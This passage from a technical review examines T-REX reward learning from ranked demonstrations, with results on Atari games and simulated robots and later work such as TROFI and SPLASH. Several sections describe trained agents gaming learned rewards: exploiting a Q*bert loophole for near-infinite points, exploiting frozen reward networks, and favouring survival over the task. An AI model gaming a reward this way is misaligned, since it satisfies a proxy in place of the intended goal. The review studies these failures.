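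In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained image networks to predict the game's own reward at each step, without masking the score. On Seaquest, the prediction depended mainly on the score display. The display changes at the moment the reward arrives, so the network could detect a reward from any change in those pixels, without reading the digits. On Breakout, the display updates one step late, and the prediction depended on the ball instead. Removing the score left the Breakout predictions unchanged and made the Seaquest predictions much noisier.

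That delay would not protect T-REX, which learns from the ranking of whole games. The displayed score is a running total, and the better game usually has the higher one. A network could therefore rank most snippets correctly from the score alone, without learning anything about bricks. Such a reward might even train a good agent, since the goal of the game is to raise the score. But the experiment would then not show whether T-REX works on tasks without a scoreboard, the tasks it is meant for.

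The mask is a small piece of supervision, because whoever draws it has to know the game well enough to tell which displays track progress. Two teams can choose differently, and on Enduro, Christiano and colleagues covered the speedometer. A mask can also hide useful information. In Seaquest, a submarine that runs out of air is lost, and a reward network without the oxygen meter in its input has little evidence from which to learn this. Other informative displays can be left uncovered, as the Enduro odometer was, and the learned reward depended partly on it. The odometer rises throughout the race, so it may have served as a substitute score.

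### Whole games for Enduro

Enduro was also the game where short snippets failed, so Brown and colleagues switched to whole games with some observations left out. A likely reason is that points come from overtaking, and a snippet of 50 to 100 observations lasts only a few seconds. In that time, a good driver and a bad one look much the same on an open road.

Comparing whole games removes the wrong labels, because each label now describes exactly what the network receives. Keeping only some of the frames shortens the sums of predicted rewards, and varying the interval between those frames yields many different training pairs from the same few comparisons. The drawback is that comparing whole games makes it harder to identify which parts of a game deserve reward. Brown and colleagues trained this network for 10,000 steps, compared with 30,000 for the other games.

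### Scoring play better than any demonstration

A low training loss only shows that the network orders the demonstrations correctly. To check whether its scores keep rising for better play, Brown and colleagues plotted predicted return against true return for further games, some much better than the best demonstration. They rescaled the predictions to the range of the true returns, since the scale of a learned reward is arbitrary. If the reward extrapolates well, the points to the right of the best demonstration in these *extrapolation plots* continue the upward trend rather than scatter.

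The trend continued on Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, but the correlation was weaker on Pong, Q\*bert and Hero. Among the robots, the correlation was strong for HalfCheetah and Hopper and weaker for Ant.

This is good evidence that the network learned more than the order of twelve games. It doesn't show that the network learned the right reward, because each return is summed over a whole game. A network that gave every frame the same positive reward would also produce a rising line in any game where better players last longer. The plots also cover only the games that went into them, whereas a reinforcement learning algorithm will search for whatever screens the network scores highly, including some that ordinary play never reaches. Drawing the plots also requires the true score, which someone using T-REX on a real task wouldn't have.

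A weak correlation doesn't always mean failure either. On Q\*bert, the trained agent far outscored the demonstrations by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge, a trick none of them included.

### Attention maps and extreme frames

Brown and colleagues also tested which pixels affected the predicted reward. They covered a 3 × 3 patch of one frame with the game's background colour, ran the network again and recorded the absolute change in predicted reward. Repeating this at every position in all four frames takes 26,896 runs per observation. They then added up the changes for each pixel to make a heatmap, which they call an attention map. They adapted the method from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), which blurs a region instead of painting over it.

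They made these maps for the observations with the highest and lowest predicted reward among the games in the extrapolation plots.

| Game | Highest reward | Lowest reward | Pixels with most effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider | Player destroys an enemy ship | Enemy shot destroys the player's ship | Enemy ships, shots |
| Breakout | Many bricks gone, ball about to hit another | Wall intact | Remaining bricks, some effect from ball and paddle |
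| Enduro | Car overtakes another | Car falls behind | Player's car, other cars, roadside, odometer |
| Seaquest | Submarine with no threat nearby | Enemy about to hit the submarine | Nearby enemies, submarine |
| Space Invaders | All aliens gone, barriers intact | Start of the game | Barriers, and aliens where there are any |
| Pong | Not described | Not described | Ball, some effect from paddles |
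| Q\*bert | Second level | Hard to interpret | Stairs, with no clear meaning |
| Hero | Hard to interpret | Bomb kills the player's character | Character, walls, explosion |

In Space Invaders, the network gave the highest reward to a screen cleared of aliens, even though no demonstration had cleared it. Fewer aliens presumably went with a higher rank in the demonstrations, and the network extrapolated that trend to zero.

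The Breakout frames are less reassuring because they suggest that the network rewards bricks already being missing rather than the act of breaking them. In Seaquest, players score points by shooting enemies and rescuing divers, but the learned reward is highest when nothing dangerous is near, which could favour avoiding danger.

### What such maps can establish

Brown and colleagues claim only that the maps "suggest" that the networks learn relevant features. Even that claim needs care, because the maps depend on what the patch puts in place of the original pixels. On the cleared Space Invaders screen, the patch paints background colour over empty background, so the map must be blank wherever an alien used to be, even if the aliens' absence is the whole reason for the high reward. On Breakout, the patch is roughly the size of a brick, so covering a brick looks much like breaking it. That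 makes the Breakout map more informative, although it shows only the absolute change in reward, not whether the reward went up or down.

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, measured this dependence for agents that choose actions. Maps made with solid patches passed a basic check, changing when random weights replaced the network's learned ones. The second test started from a fully hidden screen and uncovered pixels in the map's order of importance. If the map is right, the network's output should recover quickly. On Pac-Man, with black as the hiding colour, maps made with black patches scored 3.08 for the agent's estimate of how good the screen was, against 0.53 for random maps. With random noise as the hiding material, the same maps scored 0.54 and random maps 0.85. So the maps were useful for predicting the effect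 of black patches but not of noise. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reports the same sensitivity to patch size and replacement material in its review of work on image classifiers.

A larger problem is that we can know which pixels matter without knowing why. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims that researchers had based on saliency maps of game-playing agents, and found further experimental evidence for only three. They tested some typical claims by changing the game. One Breakout agent's map highlighted the area around a tunnel through the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. When they mirrored the wall, the map did not highlight the new tunnel in the same way. In Amidar, a maze game, changing the displayed score made the agent play worse to varying degrees, but the map of the score area barely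 changed. They conclude that the maps are useful for finding hypotheses but can't confirm them.

A reward network has a simpler job than these agents, which choose actions, but the same caution applies. Michaud and colleagues learned more by testing what a map suggested. In a small grid world, an agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal square, and the learned reward took as input the screens before and after each move. A map showed that it depended almost entirely on the second screen, so they guessed that it gave 1 whenever no goal was visible there. They then tested it on screens that the game never produces. The output was close to 1 when they deleted the goal, as if the agent had reached it, and close to 0 when they added a second goal, even if the agent had reached one of the two.

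Although that reward is clearly wrong, an agent that Michaud and colleagues trained on it in a world with two goals did almost exactly as well as one trained on the true reward. Without the score display, an agent trained on the noisy Seaquest reward still scored 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. The map correctly showed that the output would change, but not how that would affect behaviour. Multiplying every reward by a hundred doesn't change the best policy, even though the output changes enormously. Swapping the rewards of the two best states can ruin the policy while barely changing the output. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) addresses part of this problem by simplifying a learned reward before anyone inspects it.

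Most later work still starts with a guess and then tests it by intervening. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates written explanations of why a language model's reward network prefers one answer to another, and checks them with interventions in both directions. Maps of a trained network are hard to check because nobody knows the network's true inner workings. To address this, *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) rebuilds the Atari console as a program through which gradients can flow, and matches the original emulator exactly on 64 games. Researchers can now try a mapping method on a complicated system whose every step they know. A method that fails there deserves little trust on a reward network, though passing wouldn't prove that it works on one.

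The most direct check on T-REX replaces its network with small decision trees, which are easier to read. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) fitted such trees to the same Atari demonstrations with the same pairwise loss. Each branch of a tree sends a screen left or right, and each end point holds a reward. To interpret a branch, they looked at the screens it sent most firmly each way.

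On Breakout, the tree gave reward for bricks that were already gone and showed no sign of detecting the ball hitting one. This is consistent with the frames that the T-REX network scored highest and lowest. On Beam Rider, the tree gave a high reward when a shot was about to hit an enemy and none when the enemy exploded. The explosion is a yellow flash, and the screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life. The T-REX network, by contrast, gave its highest reward to a frame with a destroyed enemy.

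However, when Kalra and Brown trained agents on each kind of reward, both sets of agents moved to one side of the Beam Rider screen and stayed alive without ever firing. The original T-REX agents had scored about ten times as much on this game, but with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so the reward may not be the only cause. Still, Kalra and Brown could see some signs of trouble in the tree before training any agents, which they could not do with the T-REX network.

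## Training a policy on the learned reward

Once the reward network is fixed, ordinary reinforcement learning can train a new policy on its output. On Atari, the network scores the current stack of four frames at each step, and this score replaces the game's own points as the reward. Brown and colleagues trained the policy with PPO for 50 million frames per game, about 230 hours of play at the console's normal speed.

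In T-REX, PPO never receives the demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues first trained their agents by imitation and then kept pulling them towards the demonstrator's actions. T-REX does neither, so nothing holds the agent at the demonstrator's level or keeps it near the kinds of screen the reward network learned from.

### What the sigmoid does to the reward

The ranking loss doesn't fix the scale of the reward, and PPO needs a reasonable one. Ibarz and colleagues found deep reinforcement learning very sensitive to reward scale. Every 100,000 steps, they rescaled their learned reward to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, a value they had chosen by experiment. Brown and colleagues instead pass each output $x$ through the sigmoid

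$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

This needs no tuning, and it prevents one freakishly high output from swamping the rest.

The drawback of the sigmoid is that PPO no longer maximises exactly the function that T-REX fitted to the ranking. Linear rescaling multiplies all differences by the same factor, but the sigmoid shrinks differences between extreme outputs far more than differences near zero. For example, two observations with raw rewards of 0 and 5 have a higher total than two with rewards of 2 and 2 (5 against 4). After the sigmoid, the totals are 1.49 and 1.76, so the second pair scores higher. The sigmoid also limits extrapolation, because a screen far better than anything in the demonstrations can earn at most 1.

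The reward that the sigmoid gives an agent for surviving can also be large compared with the reward differences the network learned. Suppose the raw outputs lie close to zero. To assign a 95% probability that one 50-observation snippet is better than another, the network needs a gap of about 3 between their summed outputs, or 0.06 per observation. The sigmoid has a slope of one quarter at zero, so better play earns the agent about 0.015 more per step, on top of the roughly 0.5 it gets for any screen. With a discount factor of 0.99, better play is worth up to 1.5 in total, while staying alive is worth up to 50. The actual ratio depends on where the raw outputs lie, which the ranking doesn't determine.

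Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, analysed the same bias in adversarial imitation learning, where one common reward formula is always positive. In their example, an expert moves from a first state to a second and then to a goal. An agent can also step back from the second state to the first. It gets almost no reward for stepping back, because the expert never did, but it is then rewarded again for moving forward. With their reward values and a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.77, and the route with one step back has a return of 1.06.

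Kostrikov and colleagues add that a strictly positive reward makes it hard to credit an agent's success to the learned reward, since a survival bonus is often enough to solve the task. This concern also applies to T-REX on Atari. The T-REX paper doesn't include a test of an agent rewarded only for survival, but Brown and colleagues ran one for D-REX, which did better than that agent on every game except Pong. Ibarz and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding lost lives and the ends of games from the agent, so it experienced one continuous episode.

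### Results on eight Atari games

The Atari demonstrations came from PPO agents that were still learning from the true score. For most games, Brown and colleagues saved the policy every 50 updates and recorded one full game from each of 12 saved versions. They saved every fifth update on Seaquest, because PPO learns it quickly, and started at update 3,100 on Enduro, because the agent scored nothing for the first 3,000. They ranked the 12 recordings by true score. The experiment therefore tests whether a reward learned from the early part of a training run can train a new agent to score higher than the agents from that early part.

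Brown and colleagues compared T-REX with two imitation methods. Behavioural cloning from observation (BCO) learns from random play which action leads from one screen to the next, uses this to guess the demonstrator's actions, and copies them. It learned from the same 12 games as T-REX. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) is closely related to the adversarial IRL that Tucker and colleagues tried on images. GAIL performed badly with poor demonstrations, so Brown and colleagues gave it ten games played by the policy that had produced the best demonstration, along with the recorded actions.

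| Game | T-REX | Best demonstration | Average demonstration | GAIL | BCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider | 3,335.7 | 1,332 | 686.0 | 355.5 | 568 |
| Breakout | 221.3 | 32 | 14.5 | 0.28 | 13 |
| Enduro | 586.8 | 84 | 39.8 | 0.28 | 8 |
| Hero | 0 | 13,235 | 6,742.0 | 0 | 2,167 |
| Pong | −2.0 | −6 | −15.6 | −21 | −21 |
| Q\*bert | 32,345.8 | 800 | 627 | 0 | 150 |
| Seaquest | 747.3 | 600 | 373.3 | 0 | 0 |
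| Space Invaders | 1,032.5 | 600 | 332.9 | 370.2 | 88 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration on seven games and more than doubled that demonstration's score on four. GAIL beat the average demonstration only on Space Invaders, despite having better examples to learn from.

These scores somewhat overstate T-REX's typical performance, because Brown and colleagues trained with three random seeds, averaged 30 games for each, and reported the best of the three averages. They did the same for BCO and GAIL, so the comparison between methods is fair. The comparison with the demonstrations is harder to judge, because it sets T-REX's average over 30 games against the single best demonstrated game, which puts T-REX at a disadvantage.

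Three runs can differ a lot. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) trained Atari agents on the true score with an evolution strategy, which randomly perturbs a policy's weights and moves towards the versions that score best. The three Breakout runs averaged 105.7, 80 and 12.7 points, so the best was 60% above the mean. PPO may vary less than this. But someone using T-REX on a task without a score couldn't use one to pick the best run.

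The T-REX paper also gives no Atari scores for PPO agents trained equally long on the true reward, so it's unclear how much of the possible improvement T-REX achieved. The gain on Seaquest was small, and the obvious explanation, that the oxygen meter was hidden, may not be the right one. Most of the agents that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained on Seaquest's true score, with the whole screen visible, dived to the bottom, shot left and right, and soon ran out of air.

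### Pong, Hero and Q\*bert

All twelve Pong demonstrations were losses, the best by 6 points. The closer losses were presumably also longer games, so a network can explain the ranking by rewarding long games, and it has no example of a win to correct this. The trained agent still lost by 2 points on average, which fits the preference for long, close games that Brown and colleagues found in the learned reward. The rule for choosing snippets also favors long games. So does the sigmoid, because it makes the reward positive at every step. A Pong game ends when one side reaches 21 points, so an agent that wins quickly collects less reward.

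On Hero, the T-REX agents scored zero in all three runs. PPO trained on the true score had reached 13,235 points, so the learned reward probably caused the failure. Brown and colleagues attribute it to poor extrapolation and the complexity of the game, in which the player navigates a maze, blows up walls, destroys enemies and rescues people. In *SPLASH!*, Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) suggest that the different parts of a long game are hard to compare. If a snippet from a good game shows the player blowing up a wall and one from a bad game shows a fight, it isn't obvious what a network should learn from the label.

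Another possibility is that the agents learned to avoid anything dangerous. The Hero network gave its lowest reward to a screen where the player's own bomb kills the character. An agent that never sets off a bomb avoids that screen and collects a positive reward at every step, but it can't blow up any walls. This is a guess, because Brown and colleagues don't describe how the Hero agents behaved.

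Even a better reward network might have failed if it stayed fixed, since Ibarz and colleagues saw agents exploit a frozen network on some games, including Hero. A frozen network did not lead to significantly better scores on any of their nine games than one that kept receiving new labels. They saw persistent exploitation only when the network stopped receiving new labels.

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colour while an enemy called Coily gives chase. The learned reward extrapolated poorly in this game, yet the agent scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration by repeatedly luring Coily off the edge, which no demonstration showed.

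Agents trained on the game's own score can find a very similar trick. Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe one that jumped off the pyramid when the enemy was right beside it. The enemy followed and died, which earned the agent enough points for an extra life to replace the one it had just lost. The agent kept repeating this instead of trying to complete the level. The D-REX paper calls the behaviour a "known loophole" that allows nearly infinite points, and excludes Q\*bert from D-REX's average gain over the demonstrations.

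The Q\*bert score is genuine, but it's poor evidence that T-REX learned the aim of the game. It's also unclear why the learned reward favoured the trick. One possible reason is that extra lives make the game longer, and every additional step adds reward. Survival is unlikely to be the full explanation, though, since D-REX also did better on Q\*bert than an agent rewarded only for survival.

### 66 comparisons against 3,400

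Sorting 12 demonstrations efficiently takes only about 30 of the 66 possible comparisons. Brown and colleagues count all 66 when they compare T-REX with results from Ibarz and colleagues, which used 3,400 labels, half of the full labelling schedule. Of the seven games that both groups tested, T-REX scored higher on three: Breakout (221.3 against 85), Q\*bert (32,345.8 against 14,000) and Seaquest (747.3 against 500). It scored lower on Beam Rider (3,335.7 against 4,100), Enduro (586.8 against 1,200), Pong (−2 against 19) and Hero (0 against 35,000).

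T-REX was tested under harder conditions than the method of Ibarz and colleagues. Its demonstrations were on average 38 times worse, and it didn't use the demonstrator's actions. Ibarz and colleagues also trained their agents on four times as many frames (50 million steps of four frames each). But they used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so the performance gap on any one game may have little to do with the reward.

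The saving in human effort is smaller than the label counts imply. Each of the 3,400 labels compares two clips of about 1.7 seconds, so all of them together cover a little over three hours of video, while a single T-REX comparison covers two complete games. In both sets of results, the labels came from the hidden score, not a person.

### Demonstrations by novice humans

A partly trained PPO agent makes different mistakes from a person, so Brown and colleagues also tried human demonstrations. They took novices' playthroughs of five games from the Atari Grand Challenge dataset, removed those with duplicate scores, and selected 12 per game. They again ranked these by true score, kept the same settings, and reported the best of three seeds.

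| Game | Best human game | Average human game | T-REX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 1,275.0 | 0 |
| Ms Pacman | 1,360 | 818.3 | 550.7 |
| Q\*bert | 875 | 439.6 | 6,869.2 |
| Space Invaders | 470 | 290.0 | 1,092.0 |
| Video Pinball | 4,210 | 2,864.3 | 20,000.2 |

The Space Invaders result is close to the 1,032.5 that T-REX reached with PPO demonstrations, so the method doesn't depend on a machine demonstrator, at least on that game. Brown and colleagues give the same explanation for the failures on Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman as for Hero. In both games, the player has to navigate a maze while balancing goals such as collecting objects and avoiding enemies.

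A score of zero on Montezuma's Revenge could mean that the learned reward was bad, but Ibarz and colleagues point out that an agent can also fail to maximise a good reward. Their own agents made no progress on this game from preferences alone and needed demonstrations to guide their exploration. A T-REX agent has to explore without that help. Checking how well the learned reward scored successful human games would help separate the two explanations, but the T-REX paper gives no such test for this game.

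### Five networks for the walking robots

For the MuJoCo robots, Brown and colleagues trained five reward networks on different random snippet pairs. They divided each network's output by its standard deviation, so that a network with larger outputs wouldn't dominate, and used the average as the reward for PPO. Averaging makes the reward harder to exploit, because the other four networks are unlikely to overrate a state that one overrates by accident. Averaging doesn't correct errors that all five share because they learn from the same ranked trajectories.

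Brown and colleagues describe the torque penalty they added to this average as a standard safety prior for robots. It gives the learner one term of the true reward, but PPO with this penalty alone didn't produce forward movement. The penalty's weight relative to the learned reward depends on the normalisation, not on the ranking.

The demonstrations came from a short PPO run of 500 training steps. Brown and colleagues saved the policy every five steps and recorded a trajectory of 1,000 time steps from each saved version. They grouped these trajectories into overlapping *stages*, with only the worst in Stage 1 and better ones added in later stages. The table gives the distance travelled. "True reward" is the best result PPO achieved with the benchmark's own reward.

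| Robot and stage | Demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah 1 | 9 | 12.52 | 46.90 | 7.71 | 7.39 | 199.11 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 12 | 44.98 | 61.56 | 23.59 | 8.42 | 199.11 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 24 | 89.87 | 143.40 | 57.13 | 26.28 | 199.11 |
| Hopper 1 | 9 | 3.70 | 15.13 | 3.52 | 8.09 | 15.94 |
| Hopper 2 | 12 | 5.40 | 10.10 | 4.41 | 10.99 | 15.94 |
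| Hopper 3 | 18 | 7.95 | 15.80 | 4.58 | 12.63 | 15.94 |
| Ant 1 | 12 | 1.56 | 4.93 | 1.06 | 0.95 | 182.23 |
| Ant 2 | 40 | 54.64 | 7.34 | 26.56 | 5.84 | 182.23 |

The T-REX distances are averages over five PPO runs with five trials each, so they don't depend on one lucky seed. The strongest result is on Hopper, where T-REX learned from nine demonstrations that travelled no further than 3.70 and produced an agent that travelled 15.13, almost as far as one trained on the true reward. Better demonstrations don't always help. T-REX did worse on Hopper with the better demonstrations of stage 2 than with those of stage 1.

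On HalfCheetah, the agents moved faster than the demonstrations, mostly by improving on the demonstrated movements. In the early stages, PPO didn't find a better way of running. The stage 1 demonstrations show a crawl, and the T-REX agent crawls faster. In stage 2, its gait is a steadier version of the one in the best demonstration. Brown and colleagues call the stage 3 gait near-optimal, although the agent covers only 72% of the distance achieved with the true reward.

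T-REX clearly failed on Ant. With 40 demonstrations in stage 2, it scored 7.34, compared with 54.64 for the best demonstration and 26.56 for BCO, which copied that demonstration. PPO trained on the true reward reached 182.23, so the problem again seems to lie in the learned reward. Brown and colleagues connect the failure to the weaker correlation they found between predicted and true returns for Ant. T-REX did succeed on Ant in stage 1, but the robot travelled less than 3% of the distance it did under PPO with the true reward.

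### Training from recorded data only

PPO needs a simulator in which an agent can fail for millions of steps. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025), in *TROFI*, replace this stage with *offline* reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings. They rank some of the recorded trajectories, learn a reward with the T-REX loss, and use it to label every step in the dataset. An existing algorithm called TD3+BC then looks for the policy

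$$\pi = \arg\max_\pi \, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[\lambda \, Q(s, \pi(s)) - (\pi(s) - a)^2\right].$$

Here $Q(s, \pi(s))$ is the estimated return, under the learned reward, of taking the policy's action in state $s$. The second term penalises the policy for departing from the recorded action $a$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. TROFI therefore encourages the policy to stay close to the demonstrator's behaviour, a constraint that T-REX had dropped. This limits how much the agent can improve but also discourages it from seeking out unfamiliar states where the learned reward may be wrong.

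Sestini and colleagues tested TROFI on 12 datasets from three simulated robots and one from a 3D city game. Its normalised scores totalled 1,051.9, compared with 1,026.4 for the same algorithm with the true reward and 616.4 for behavioural cloning. The rankings came from the true reward, as in the main T-REX experiments.

TROFI's lead over the true reward depends on how Sestini and colleagues chose the share of trajectories to rank. They used preliminary experiments to pick a separate share for each dataset, which favours TROFI. They also published results for fixed shares of 5%, 10%, 50% and 100%. When any one of these is used throughout, TROFI's scores on the 12 robot datasets total between 960 and 987, compared with 992 for the true reward. That is still a good result for a learned reward, particularly as 5% of a Hopper dataset can mean only ten ranked trajectories.

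On some datasets, policies trained on the learned reward did much better than those trained on the true one, for example scoring 80.3 against 59.3 on a medium-quality Hopper dataset. Sestini and colleagues think that TD3+BC can estimate returns more accurately under the learned reward. On a similar HalfCheetah dataset, the correlation between estimated and actual returns was 0.56 with the learned reward and 0.14 with the true one. Rescaling the true reward also improved performance there, so the learned reward's advantage may come from values that are easier to train on rather than from extra information about the task.

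The 3D game results are weak evidence of the learned reward's quality, because methods that didn't use it scored almost as well. TROFI scored 34.5, compared with 33.8 for cloning and 33.1 for TD3+BC with the same constant reward at every step. On a set of tasks with a simulated robot hand, TROFI totaled only 128.4, compared with 706.6 for cloning. TD3+BC did no better with the true reward, totaling 124.0, so the problem was the algorithm. Replacing TD3+BC with IQL, another offline method, raised TROFI's total to 588.3.

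### Games too long for snippets

Crowley and colleagues designed SPLASH for long tasks with an opponent and tested it on capture-the-flag between two teams of two boats. A short snippet may show a boat guarding its flag or sailing towards the other side, but neither behaviour is a good indication of who is winning. SPLASH therefore compares whole games and keeps one time step in 40, much as T-REX did for Enduro. It ranks games with D-REX's noise method, but drops any pair in which the game ranked higher had a lower score or a worse outcome.

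A further change concerns games in which a team loses ground. T-REX's timing rule favours rewards that rise as a game goes on, which makes little sense for a team that is being beaten. SPLASH adds a loss that compares the reward $R$ of a game's final state with that of a starting state:

$$-\psi \log \frac{e^{R(s_{\text{end}})}}{e^{R(s_{\text{start}})} + e^{R(s_{\text{end}})}},$$

where $\psi$ is 1 for a win, −1 for a defeat and 0 for a draw. For a win, this is the usual ranking loss applied to two single states, and it pushes the final reward above the starting one. For a defeat it pushes the final reward below. The expression then has no lower bound, so the network can always reduce the loss by making the final state look worse. Two other terms penalise abrupt changes in reward from one sampled state to the next, which works against this.

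In simulation, SPLASH's predicted returns were much closer to the true ones than D-REX's, including for games better than any in the training set. SPLASH's reward rose when the team captured a flag and fell when the opponents captured one, while the D-REX reward was too noisy to show this clearly.

The match results in the paper come from policies cloned from human demonstrations, not from policies trained on the learned reward. Crowley and colleagues collected 50 demonstrations in which the player chose among manoeuvres such as "attack", "guard" and "retreat" instead of steering directly. A policy cloned from these choices won 99 of 100 simulated games against a scripted opponent, whereas one cloned from the low-level steering commands won 2. The first policy also played three games with real boats on the Charles River in Boston, winning one, losing one and drawing one. Crowley and colleagues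 take the river games as evidence that SPLASH can learn accurate rewards for realistic tasks, but the boats were following the cloned policy. The team hasn't yet trained an agent on the SPLASH reward, so the reward's resistance to exploitation is untested.

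## Rankings from people and from watching a learner improve

The main T-REX experiments ranked demonstrations by their true score, so every pair was in the right order. Someone who already has that score has little need for T-REX. Brown and colleagues therefore also tested rankings that contain mistakes: a true ranking they had scrambled, votes from paid raters, and the order in which a learning agent produced its attempts.

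### Scrambling the Hopper ranking

For the first test, they sorted the nine stage 1 Hopper demonstrations by true return, then swapped randomly chosen neighbours in the list. More swaps put more of the 36 pairs in the wrong order. They averaged nine runs at each noise level and found that T-REX tolerated up to about 15% wrong pairs and that performance fell gradually as noise increased.

That is five or six wrong pairs, and they are probably fairly harmless, because swapping two neighbours in the ranking reverses only one pair, and their returns may hardly differ. The test doesn't cover the errors of a person who misunderstands the task, who could put the worst attempt above the best or make the same mistake in every comparison.

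### Votes from Mechanical Turk

For a more realistic test, Brown and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare the 12 PPO demonstrations for each Atari game. A worker read a short description of the game's goal, watched two videos side by side, and chose the better one or "Not Sure". Each pair received six labels, and the most common answer became the training label. Brown and colleagues dropped pairs where the vote was tied or "Not Sure" won, which left 54 to 59 of each game's 66 pairs.

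As before, the T-REX scores come from the best of three training runs.

| Game | Correct labels | Accuracy | Best demonstration | T-REX, workers' labels | T-REX, true ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 52 of 59 | 88.1% | 32 | 253.2 | 221.3 |
| Space Invaders | 50 of 59 | 84.7% | 600 | 1,005.3 | 1,032.5 |
| Seaquest | 45 of 56 | 80.4% | 600 | 655.3 | 747.3 |
| Pong | 43 of 54 | 79.6% | −6 | −13.0 | −2.0 |
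| Hero | 45 of 58 | 77.6% | 13,235 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Q\*bert | 44 of 58 | 75.9% | 800 | 66,082 | 32,345.8 |
| Beam Rider | 34 of 54 | 63.0% | 1,332 | 3,457.2 | 3,335.7 |
| Enduro | 34 of 58 | 58.6% | 84 | 0.03 | 586.8 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration on five of the eight games, compared with seven under the true ranking. The two it lost were Pong and Enduro. (The main text of the paper gives the range of accuracy as 63% to 88%, but its appendix has Enduro at 58.6%.)

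Brown and colleagues expect these labels to be about as bad as human labels get, since the workers hadn't played the demonstrated games and some may have clicked at random to collect the fee. Label accuracy was a poor predictor of which games succeeded. Pong's labels were far more accurate than Beam Rider's, but Pong's score dropped by 11 points and Beam Rider's didn't drop. The 15% error limit from Hopper doesn't apply here either, because Seaquest, Q\*bert and Beam Rider all succeeded with more errors than that.

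### Why Beam Rider worked and Enduro didn't

The labels were correct for 34 of 54 pairs in Beam Rider and 34 of 58 in Enduro, which is not much better than guessing. Someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about 4% of the time for Beam Rider and about 12% of the time for Enduro.

Cutting the games into snippets doesn't average these errors away. T-REX trains on 6,000 snippet pairs but has only 54 labels, so it uses each label, right or wrong, about 110 times. The workers may mostly have confused games of similar quality, which would do little harm, but Brown and colleagues don't report which pairs the workers got wrong.

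A more likely explanation is the timing rule, under which the snippet from the game labelled better never starts before the other one. Suppose the workers wrongly prefer a 20-point game of Breakout to a 30-point game. T-REX then compares a snippet from the 20-point game with one from the same point or earlier in the 30-point game. The later snippet often shows fewer bricks, so it may deserve the higher reward even though the ranking of the full games is wrong. The rule can compensate for wrong labels in any game where the screen changes steadily with progress.

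Enduro didn't have this protection, because Brown and colleagues trained its reward on whole games. The network could learn which driving was better only from the labels, and 41% of them were wrong. The Beam Rider agent scored about the same with 20 wrong labels as with none, which also fits the idea that the labels mattered little there. Training on random labels with the timing rule in place would settle the question, but the T-REX paper doesn't include this test.

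### Ordering attempts by training time

Brown and colleagues tested whether the order in which a learning agent makes its attempts could replace the ranking. They sorted the same MuJoCo demonstrations by when PPO had produced them during training and assumed that later ones were better. The table gives the distance travelled.

| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, time order |
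| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.52 | 46.90 | 51.39 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 44.98 | 61.56 | 54.90 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.87 | 143.40 | 154.67 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.70 | 15.13 | 10.66 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.40 | 10.10 | 11.41 |
| Hopper 3 | 7.95 | 15.80 | 11.17 |
| Ant 1 | 1.56 | 4.93 | 5.55 |
| Ant 2 | 54.64 | 7.34 | 1.28 |

Time-ordered T-REX beat the best demonstration in every case except Ant stage 2, where T-REX with the true ranking also failed to do so. It scored higher than T-REX with the true ranking in four of the eight cases, although some of those leads are well within the spread between runs (the standard deviation on HalfCheetah stage 3 was 57). The paper's text says time-ordered T-REX beat both imitation methods in every case except Ant stage 2, but its results also show GAIL ahead on Hopper stage 3, by 12.63 to 11.17.

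These experiments still made some use of the true reward. The PPO agent trained on it, and Brown and colleagues used it to sort the demonstrations into stages. An observer watching a person learn would have no control over the training or the sorting.

The assumption that later attempts are better fails when the learner stops improving or gets worse. Once performance levels off, the order of attempts no longer indicates their quality, and a learner who tries a new technique may do badly for a while before improving. Attempts made close together are also more likely to be out of order than attempts far apart, so it helps to space them out. A learner's habits can also change over training without making the attempts any better, and a network fitted to time order may reward the new habits too. D-REX does not need a learner's history because it gets its rankings by adding noise to a finished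 policy.

### Working backwards from a change in behaviour

Time-ordered T-REX uses only the order of the attempts. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, get more out of a learner by looking at how its choice of actions changes. They assume that a learner with policy $\pi_1$ estimates the return $Q^{\pi_1}(s,a)$ of each action and then moves to the policy

$$\pi_2(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q^{\pi_1}(s,a)}{\alpha}\right).$$

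Here $Q^{\pi_1}$ includes a bonus, scaled by $\alpha$, for keeping the choice of actions varied. The learner therefore never drops an action completely, and how often it takes a poor action indicates how poor that action is.

An observer who knows both policies can run this formula backwards. Taking logarithms gives $Q^{\pi_1}$, up to a term that depends only on the state. Subtracting the part of $Q^{\pi_1}$ that comes from later steps leaves a reward for the current one:

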